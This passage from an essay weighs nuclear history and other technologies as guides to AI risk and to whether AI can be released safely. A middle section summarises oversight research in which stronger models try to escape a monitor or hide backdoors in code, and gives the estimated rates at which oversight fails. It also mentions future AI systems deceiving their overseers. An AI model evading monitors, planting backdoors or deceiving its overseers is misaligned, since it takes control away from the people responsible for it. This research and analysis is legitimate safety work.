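The bomb's designers were some of the best weapons physicists in the world, and they knew the experiment was dangerous. Their arithmetic was correct, but their model left out the reactions of one isotope, lithium-7. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of lawsuits over particle colliders, about 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, which the designers had counted on as fuel, and the rest was lithium-7. In the explosion the lithium-7 reacted too, and released a great deal of extra energy.

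Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to make a general point about tiny risks. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has one chance in a billion, that is its probability only if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

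The expert has calculated only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument holds. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance of a catastrophe that the argument wrongly ruled out is then about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. Almost all the danger comes from a possible flaw in the argument, and making the original calculation more precise doesn't reduce it. The real chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to leading ones.

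The same reasoning applies to Compton's limit. Someone in 1945 who saw one chance in a hundred that the ignition argument was badly wrong, and one chance in a hundred that such a mistake hid a real danger, would have put the risk at about one in ten thousand, more than thirty times what Compton told Buck he would accept. Both one-in-a-hundred figures are invented for this example, but nobody at the time had much better estimates.

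The physicists had some protection against this kind of error. They exaggerated the danger where they were unsure, so many of their mistakes would have been on the safe side. If they had underestimated nitrogen's reactivity by as much as the Bravo designers underestimated their bomb's yield, the safety factor of 1.6 would have disappeared, but only in air thousands of times hotter than a bomb could make it. The argument from the stars also did not depend on the details of the energy calculation. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of independent support, and a separate team to attack the assessment.

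Tegmark had worked on this problem before he turned to AI. Operators had run a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory for five years, relying on a safety report based partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies. In 2005 Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to notice. They corrected for this and still estimated the risk of a catastrophe at below one in a trillion a year, so the collider had probably been safe even though its operators had relied on a flawed argument.

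### The warnings about using the bomb

Many of the scientists in Compton's laboratory were less worried about ignition than about what would follow if the bomb worked. A committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck and including his fellow physicist Leo Szilard, finished a report on the question on 11 June 1945. They argued that other countries would be able to build bombs within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control the weapons. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other nations.

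Five days later, a panel of four scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Compton, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The panel saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and officials kept to the plan.

Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July, the day after the first test. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had made their surrender terms public and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, where General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, held it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

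The scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. In a poll of 150 of them at Chicago that July, only 15 percent wanted the military to use it in whatever way was most effective. The most popular choice, with 46 percent, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. That phrase was vague enough that people could later disagree about whether Hiroshima had been such a demonstration.

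Franck's committee foresaw the arms race fairly accurately without calculating anything. But it could not make anyone wait, and the people who decided were at war and had spent three years building the weapon. A scientist inside an AI company today has more ways to be heard, including resigning in public, but still cannot stop a release alone.

### The "Oppenheimer moment"

Writers on AI now invoke this history with the phrase "Oppenheimer moment". When the film *Oppenheimer* came out in 2023, its director, Christopher Nolan, said that leading AI researchers were using the phrase for the present, by which he meant a time when scientists ask what they are responsible for. Michael Klare, a scholar of security studies, instead defines it in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* (The Nation, October 2025) as a time when senior officials choose to unleash a potentially cataclysmic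 technology "without knowing the consequences of doing so" and without rigorous safeguards. In his account, the original Oppenheimer moment was the decision in 1945 to speed up work on the bomb after Germany's defeat had removed the reason for building it. The new one is Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Klare describes as a blueprint for unfettered development by companies.

Klare's account of 1945 does not quite fit this definition. He writes that after the test Oppenheimer and his associates were aware that they were about to inflict mass death and would spur other countries to build bombs. If so, they went ahead knowing the main consequences, which is a serious charge but a different one from acting in ignorance. Officials who don't know a technology's effects need better evidence, but if they know the effects and accept them, someone else needs the power to stop them.

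Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, an opinion piece by a sponsor of AI bills in Congress, gives Oppenheimer the opposite role. It presents him as the man who warned of an arms race after the war and whose government did not listen. The two writers agree that governments should put safeguards in place early, but the phrase itself establishes very little, because Oppenheimer can represent either recklessness or foresight.

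The decision Klare condemned has not proved final either. Hashim and colleagues noted that by late 2026 the administration that made it was in practice already close to licensing advanced models. Unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, which could not be undone, the rules on AI can still be tightened for the next model.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

Tegmark draws a narrower lesson from 1945, that AI companies should calculate the probability of humans losing control of a superintelligence. He calls this probability the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he told The Guardian in May 2025. He thought that if several companies calculated it and agreed, the result would create the political will for international safety rules. The Guardian also reported that he had made such a calculation and found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential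 threat.

The research behind the proposal is about oversight, the use of a weaker but trusted AI to supervise a stronger one. Engels and colleagues treat this as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a stronger Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They give each player an Elo rating, as in chess, and the difference between the ratings determines the Guard's chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

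With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead at that game, the Guard wins about one time in eleven. The researchers also needed to know how general ability relates to skill at a game, since one does not translate directly into the other. They expected skill to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

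They had existing language models play four games against each other:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two opposed debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it.
- In Wargames, an AI at an imaginary company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens and decides who won.

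Stronger models did not always make better Houdinis. In Wargames, a Houdini's success at escaping hardly changed with its general ability, while stronger Guards did better. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked, and those working backdoors were no more likely to fool the inspector.

The researchers then estimated the chance of success for a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and a chain of three steps that each work 80 percent of the time works only 51 percent of the time. With a gap of 400 points of general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and the best number of steps for each game, they estimated success at 51.7 percent in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor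 Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The Debate result is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

Tegmark's 90 percent is very close to the failure rates in the last two games, 90.0 and 90.6 percent, though the paper does not combine its results into one overall figure. Reading these figures as the chance of losing control requires several assumptions. The Houdinis resisted oversight because the researchers told them to, so the results measure how often oversight fails against an AI that is trying to defeat it, not how likely a real system is to try. One also has to assume that a 400-point gap is the right one, that the straight lines continue beyond the tested models, that the steps in the chain are independent, and that acting out an escape in a story resembles escaping. The success rates fall further as the gap grows, so a different gap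 would give a different constant. The players were models available by early 2025, such as GPT-4o, and today's systems are far more capable.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the work a small first step and suggest that their formula could estimate the Compton constant once researchers apply it to more realistic settings. By that standard, the games do not yet provide an estimate, and Tegmark's 90 percent figure goes beyond the paper.

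They also point out that if companies take the same risk at regular intervals, the probability that humans are still in control shrinks each time. With a 1 percent risk each year, that probability would fall to one half after about 69 years. With a 10 percent risk, it would take less than seven. A company that calculated the constant for a single system would therefore have estimated only part of the total risk, because its competitors' systems and its own next model would add to it.

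### Could anyone calculate it?

The physicists of the 1940s had great advantages. They knew which reaction to fear, they could put an upper limit on how often it would happen, and they could use conservation of energy to work out the conditions it needed to spread. When they were unsure of a quantity, they could assume the most dangerous plausible value and check whether their calculations still showed that the air would not burn. Later experimenters could measure that quantity in an accelerator without setting off a bomb.

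There is no accepted theory of how humans would lose control of an AI, and so no equivalent of the safety factor. Nobody knows how to set an upper limit on how well a future system could deceive its overseers, and a system, unlike nitrogen, could change its behaviour in response to the test. Without such a theory, expert estimates of the probability of losing control vary widely. Engels and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks it negligible; Amodei, who estimated 10 to 20 percent in 2023; and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who has put it high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. Irving's 50 percent falls within this range. Physicists who disagreed about ignition could look for the error in a shared equation, which these experts don't have.

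A calculated figure might even do harm. A company that wants to release a model can choose assumptions that make its risk look small, and "0.01 percent" would sound more reassuring than an admission that the risk is unknown. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, such a figure would deserve almost no weight, because the chance of an error in the calculation would be far greater than the calculated risk. Agreement among several companies would add little if they had all used the same method.

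A developer that cannot put a number on the risk has shown how little it knows. If engineers could not say whether a bridge had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-two chance of collapsing, nobody would take that as a reason to open it to traffic. This is the best argument for Tegmark's proposal, and it works even if his own 90 percent is badly wrong. The risk may still be low, but a developer that cannot estimate it cannot honestly describe it as acceptably small.

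Still, if no company could calculate a credible figure for many years, requiring one would amount to a ban. A more practical demand would borrow from nuclear reactor safety. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators aim for less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers cannot observe enough meltdowns to check that directly, so they estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail and combine the results. AI developers could start with similarly narrow questions, such as how often a particular monitor catches a model that is trying to plant a backdoor in the company's own code. An outside team could repeat the measurement and try to get past the monitor. Each answer could be proved wrong, but together they would not add up to a Compton constant, because nobody has a complete list of the ways control could fail.

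Developers could also decide in advance how much risk would make them stop, as Compton told Buck he had done. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, does not specify an acceptable probability of severe harm. A company can set such a limit before it knows how to calculate the risk, and publishing it would give outsiders a standard to hold the company to once estimates are available.

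## How far nuclear weapons and other past technologies are a guide to AI

Physicists could settle by calculation whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but most people who compare AI with the bomb are also thinking of the arms race, the treaties that slowed it, and the power of a few people to decide for everyone. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have likened AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the nuclear comparison has prevailed. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

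Some people compare AI with nuclear weapons because they want to borrow the methods that limited the weapons' spread. Others want to show that releasing powerful AI widely is reckless. These are separate arguments, and the same difference between the technologies can make nuclear-style treaties less suitable for AI and a careless release more dangerous.

### Nuclear weapons and AI, feature by feature

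A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while people use the same AI model to translate letters, write software and plan lessons. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) makes this its first objection to the comparison and insists that AI is not a weapon. The objection weakens the claim that wide deployment is dangerous, since most use of a chatbot is harmless and withholding it would deprive people of its benefits. But the variety of uses also makes the dangerous ones hard to separate from the rest. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors know what to look for. There is no similar test for a model that helps chemists find new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Its developer can add safeguards, but cannot release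 the useful abilities without the dangerous ones.

Governments built the first atomic bombs in secret and had no reason to sell them, whereas companies build nearly all frontier AI models and make money by spreading them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, rates the economic incentives for developing nuclear weapons as weak and the value of AI as extreme in both war and commerce. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, and he thinks the same is not true of stopping AI. These commercial incentives strengthen the claim that wide deployment is dangerous, because a company that must earn back a huge investment has a motive to release a model before it has finished studying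 it. But a government can regulate a company on its own territory much more easily than it can restrain a rival state. When the United States opened nuclear technology to private firms in 1954, it did so under a single federal regulator (de La Bruyère, 2025).

The comparison with nuclear weapons is closer when it comes to the builders' motives. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to examine why scientists kept working on something they believed could wipe out humanity. He finds their reasons "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today, and concludes that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will very probably build it. If he is right, a developer's own fears are not much of a safeguard.

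Nuclear programmes are fairly easy to find because they need scarce materials and large, distinctive equipment. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Klyman and Piliero see some hope in this, since the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the necessary computing power. Horowitz and Kahn are more doubtful, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China and improvements in algorithms that let developers do more with less computing power. Even perfect control of chips would mainly limit who can train a frontier model, and would do little about how people use one already released. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) traces the deeper problem to the difference between physical and cognitive verification. Inspectors have no way to measure what a model knows or intends as they can weigh uranium. Poor visibility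 is bad for treaties, and it modestly strengthens the case for care before release, because a dangerous use would be hard to find afterwards.

Nuclear weapons and AI differ most in how easily they can be copied. Every new bomb needs its own plutonium, while a model's weights can be copied almost for free. Arms control depends on counting weapons and materials, so the case for applying its methods to AI is much weaker. Easy copying greatly strengthens the case for care before a developer publishes weights and for guarding them against theft, but it adds little to the case against releasing a hosted chatbot.

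A bomb does most of its damage at once and in a known place. Gibbons describes the harm from AI as happening later, when other people use a released model maliciously. The delay gives a developer time to notice misuse and respond, so releasing a model is less final than launching a missile. But this weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons only if someone is looking for the harm, because small harms spread over millions of users are harder to see than a ruined city and harder to trace to the decision that caused them.

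Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful as it improves. This weakens a common argument for hurrying, because a country that holds back a model for a few months falls somewhat behind but is not left defenceless. They accept that superintelligence, if anyone achieves it, might change this.

After Hiroshima, the danger of nuclear weapons was obvious. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) traces the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. AI has produced no comparable shock, and its accident risks can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) observe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The lack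 of such a disaster is some evidence that the systems released so far are not catastrophic, but poor evidence about more powerful ones. If AI follows the same pattern as nuclear and chemical weapons, governments may agree on strict rules only after a disaster.

Nuclear history also has nothing much like the launch of ChatGPT. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. The export of civilian reactors comes closest. Canada supplied India with a research reactor on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. The reactor started up in 1960 and produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, after which the supplier countries tightened their export rules. India's promise was a little like the terms a person accepts before using a chatbot, but supplying one reactor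 to one country is a much smaller release than giving a chatbot to a billion users. Nobody has ever released nuclear weapons to the public, so their history cannot show whether mass release is dangerous or safe.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

With so many differences, the comparison might seem useless. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that it is not. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works. She kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only argued for stretching existing agreements to cover particular military uses. Following up references brought in some more, and she ended with 43.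 They address four problem areas:

- Early development. Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would let key ideas leak. A leading AI developer therefore cannot count on a long head start in which to do its safety work at the last moment.
- International security. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investing in safety can increase the danger, by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.
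- International institutions. Many scholars consider an "IAEA for AI", but most of them stress its limits, such as the difficulty of monitoring software.
- Domestic safety regulation. Scholars here look at nuclear power stations, aviation and medicine. They are the most optimistic group, and some would make developers demonstrate in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed level.

Hatz's main finding is that scholars use the comparison in several ways that do not depend on close similarity. They borrow precise terms for rivalry between states from deterrence theory, even where the rivalry works differently. They use failed nuclear policies as examples of what to avoid. And because statesmen once seriously discussed putting the bomb under international ownership, equally bold ideas about AI no longer sound absurd.

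This is a fair defence of the scholarship, but the standard is generous, because if even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI counts as a useful lesson, hardly any comparison could be useless. Hatz also selected works that set out to learn from nuclear history, which mostly leaves out scholars who thought the exercise pointless. A comparison can be useful in all these ways without showing that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

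### The Baruch Plan

Scholars most often draw their warnings from the Baruch Plan. In March 1946 a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with a military use. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would hand them over in stages. Zaidi and Dafoe stress how rare it was for influential people in a country with such a monopoly to consider giving it up.

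The financier Bernard Baruch hardened the proposal before presenting it to the United Nations on 14 June. Williams (2005) quotes him telling the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". His version removed the Security Council veto from atomic matters and promised swift punishment for violators. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States would have given up much. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed almost the reverse, keeping the veto and destroying all atomic weapons within three months. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

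Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that its failure needs no single explanation. By the middle of 1946 American officials had lost whatever hope they had and, like the Soviets, were negotiating for propaganda. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will reject any AI agreement that does the same. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful because by then the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Rivals could raise the Soviets' objection against Amodei's proposal for pacing AI, since democracies would set the limits while they were ahead.

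Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Governments did create the IAEA in 1957, though it was much weaker than the body Baruch wanted. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. Meanwhile, the number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. If an AI treaty took as long, it would come too late to govern the next few generations of models. This supports the view of LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home is more urgent.

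### The critics' case

Horowitz and Kahn believe the nuclear comparison is harmful. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control an ingredient that others can't get elsewhere. In their view, AI has no such ingredient, so an imitation of the International Atomic Energy Agency would take up time and energy and then disappoint. They would rather build on bodies that already set standards, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

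Klyman and Piliero would limit how states use AI more than what AI they possess. One precedent they draw on is the agreement under which the American and Soviet navies stopped certain dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. Neither side had to give up a ship, so the agreement survived changes in technology. They also want governments to consider requiring rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before companies deploy advanced AI commercially. The FDA, which Horowitz and Kahn admire, keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. A person can therefore reject the nuclear comparison entirely and still want strict testing before release.

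Gibbons accepts one part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Members of Congress have proposed limits on that authority, and most Americans are uncomfortable with it, according to polls. Gibbons sees company heads such as Altman and Amodei as individuals who also make decisions that could eventually harm millions. Her worry is sound, and the companies' position is in one way worse, because voters at least choose the president. But a launch order may leave only minutes for anyone to object, whereas a company prepares a release over weeks or months, which is long enough for outsiders to check it if the law gives them access.

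In *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack say they think AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and people would starve even in countries that had not been bombed. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI disrupts global systems in a similarly uncertain and cascading way, through disinformation, polarisation and fake media. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

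The parallel with nuclear weapons fits the slow social harms that safety tests tend to miss, although someone still has to show that AI is causing them. The smoke from a nuclear war is a better example of deploying a technology before understanding it than the fear that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists did not work out what that smoke might do to the climate until the early 1980s, almost four decades after Hiroshima. By then the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads.

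### How long harm took to appear in other technologies

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a study by Vermeer that compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found that none was a perfect fit. Imperfect precedents can still help us estimate how long the harm from a widely used product takes to appear, though the nuclear bomb is no guide to that.

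Thalidomide's harm took about four years to discover. The German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in October 1957 and advertised it as unusually safe, though the company had not tested it on pregnant animals. Women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies had severe defects, often shortened or missing limbs. Such defects were so rare and conspicuous that doctors in Germany and Australia linked them to the drug in 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew it that November. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA had kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

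Thalidomide is the strongest precedent for requiring approval before release, but tests can miss harms they aren't designed to detect, and rats, a standard laboratory animal, are largely resistant to the drug's effect on the unborn. Approval requirements may also reduce innovation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the US law passed in response to thalidomide had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market, though economists dispute how much of the fall it caused. Doctors now prescribe thalidomide again, for leprosy and a blood cancer, under strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

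Leaded petrol, the example Collingridge used for his dilemma, took far longer. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous, but when leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in 1923, they did not know whether the small amounts in exhaust would hurt the public. After several refinery workers died in 1924, the manufacturer suspended sales and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee. It examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over roughly seven months and found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer experience might reveal damage that took longer to appear. Sales resumed. The government did not carry out the long studies the committee had asked for, and industry paid for most of the research for decades.

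It was 1979 before Herbert Needleman linked lead in children's teeth to lower scores on intelligence tests. American regulators had begun cutting lead in gasoline a few years earlier, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. There was a pause, but it failed because a study of a few months could detect only quick and obvious poisoning. An AI company that delays a model by two weeks, or even six months, would be no better able to detect a slow decline in how well people learn or reason.

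Social media is harder to judge because researchers still disagree about how much harm it has done. When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, hardly anyone had studied how such a service would affect teenagers or politics. The company had first introduced it college by college, and the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin later used that staggered roll-out to show that students' mental health worsened once Facebook reached their campus. They published their result in 2022, some eighteen years after the roll-out began, although anyone could have started collecting the evidence at the time. Correction has been slow and partial, and Australia began keeping under-16s off the main platforms only in December 2025. Of these cases, social media most resembles the everyday use of chatbots. Its history suggests that people learn little from a gradual release unless somebody plans to measure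 the effects, and that once nearly everyone uses a product, researchers have few non-users left for comparison.

The fears about recombinant DNA, by contrast, never came true. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because a modified bacterium might spread disease. Researchers complied. The following February about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experiments found no sign of the danger. By 1982 patients were using insulin made by modified bacteria.

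Supporters of a pause in AI often cite Asilomar, which shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, use the time well and start again. But conditions were unusually favourable. The work took place in a modest number of laboratories, most of them dependent on public money. The scientists knew which experiments worried them, and they set aside harder subjects such as biological weapons. Nobody yet had products to sell, whereas an AI company that stopped today would lose revenue to its competitors.

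Nuclear power offers a model for technologies that a society decides to use despite the danger. Engineers knew from the start that a reactor could release radiation, but not how often it would happen. In 1975 an official American study estimated that the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island was between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor ran. The study left out human error, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Human error contributed heavily to the accident, which happened in Pennsylvania in 1979, about two decades after commercial nuclear power began. Very little radiation escaped. Within the year American operators had set up a joint institute to inspect one another's plants, because a disaster at any of them could have closed them all.

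Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks AI companies are hostages of one another in the same way and could copy the arrangement. But the nuclear operators also answered to a regulator that could shut them down. According to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, nuclear licensing requires operators to show that they will adequately control the risks over a plant's lifetime. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would bring parts of this system to AI, with official hazard levels and independent examiners working inside the companies. The main obstacle is that no one has a full list of the ways an AI system could fail, which also makes it hard to calculate a Compton constant.

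Caution about nuclear power may also have done harm. One critic whom Hansen and Tickner discuss argued that fear after Three Mile Island stopped new construction and left the United States dependent on fossil fuels. They reply that cost mattered more, and that by late 1975 utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants. This is a good explanation of why construction stopped, but burning coal instead still did harm, and people who want to hold back AI need to consider what would be lost without it.

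### False alarms

People remember disasters such as thalidomide more readily than false alarms, so any list of famous precedents will probably make new technology look more dangerous than it is. The European Environment Agency faced this problem with its first volume of case histories, published in 2001, in which every case involved authorities failing to act on a warning that proved right. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms, but no suitable example emerged. Historical comparisons can also make a technology look safer than it is. Tooze observes that people tend to choose parallels with a reassuring end, and the arms race is reassuring partly because anyone able to write about it has survived it.

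Hansen and Tickner looked for the forgotten false alarms in the agency's second volume, published in 2013. They built on a count first published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist.

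Only four of the 88 cases passed: a feared return of a maize disease, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, and the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. In about a third of the cases, the danger was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, though critics had dismissed it. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the argument was about trading one risk for another.

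The count weakens the case of the writers who compiled those lists of needless rules, but it does not show that only 4 precautions in 88 are mistaken. Most of the cases came from a handful of books, so they are not a fair sample of regulation, and a large share remain undecided. If one counts only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 confirmed dangers, the proportion of false alarms rises to about one in eight. The standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to find. Hansen and Tickner note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed just one substance as probably not causing it. At least one undecided case has since become clearer. Hansen and Tickner placed mobile phones in that group, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

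A critic published by Cambridge Network reasonably objects to the rule that a fear counts only if authorities acted on it. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but the count omits this case because regulators never restricted it. The count would also omit a company's decision to abandon a harmless product, and it can't include a needless ban that prevented anyone from finding out that it was needless. It measures how often precaution is mistaken, but not how serious each mistake is.

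The swine flu case also shows that it can be hard to tell which choice is the cautious one. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain resembling the influenza that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Officials were afraid to wait, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million Americans received the new vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the programme itself caused some deaths. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. By some accounts the director of the Center for Disease Control rejected this because people might die while the doses were on their way.

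## The case for releasing in steps and managing harm as it appears

Under iterative deployment, a developer releases AI systems in steps and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI has argued for this approach more openly than any other company. Defenders of the approach want to avoid decisions like the one American officials faced in 1976, when they had to make a single decision for the whole country about swine flu vaccination before they knew whether an epidemic was coming.

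### How OpenAI explains it

In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Altman set out OpenAI's plans in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI wanted to minimize situations in which people would have "one shot to get it right". It planned to deploy weaker versions first and learn from running them, so that governments and the public could adjust to the technology and decide what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". The blogger Scott Alexander reprints the central passages in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*.

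Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained the reasoning in more detail. The company used to picture AGI as a sudden event, in which systems that could solve only toy problems would give way to systems that could change the world. If AGI arrives like that, developers can learn little about it from today's models, and the best way to prepare is to practise by treating those models with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because each system is similar enough to the next for developers to learn from it.

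OpenAI accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, in which case it might keep the model in a controlled setting, give it only to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

There are at least four arguments for this policy. People often treat them as one, but any of them could fail without the others failing.

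### What real use reveals

Testing before release can miss problems because users do things that testers did not anticipate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe several cases in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

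Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a more serious failure with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool scored well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its designers had based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made the test results look good but did not help warn doctors who did not yet suspect anything.

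These failures support the argument and also show who can be harmed when developers learn this way. Microsoft was embarrassed, whereas the sepsis tool put patients at risk. Hospitals could have learned the same thing by running the tool alongside their usual care without showing staff its predictions, then comparing those predictions with what happened. Developers do need to test their systems under real conditions, but a small trial in which nobody relies on the product is often enough. The argument for general release is stronger when the effects appear only at scale, such as changes in how people get their news.

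### Small changes and cheap mistakes

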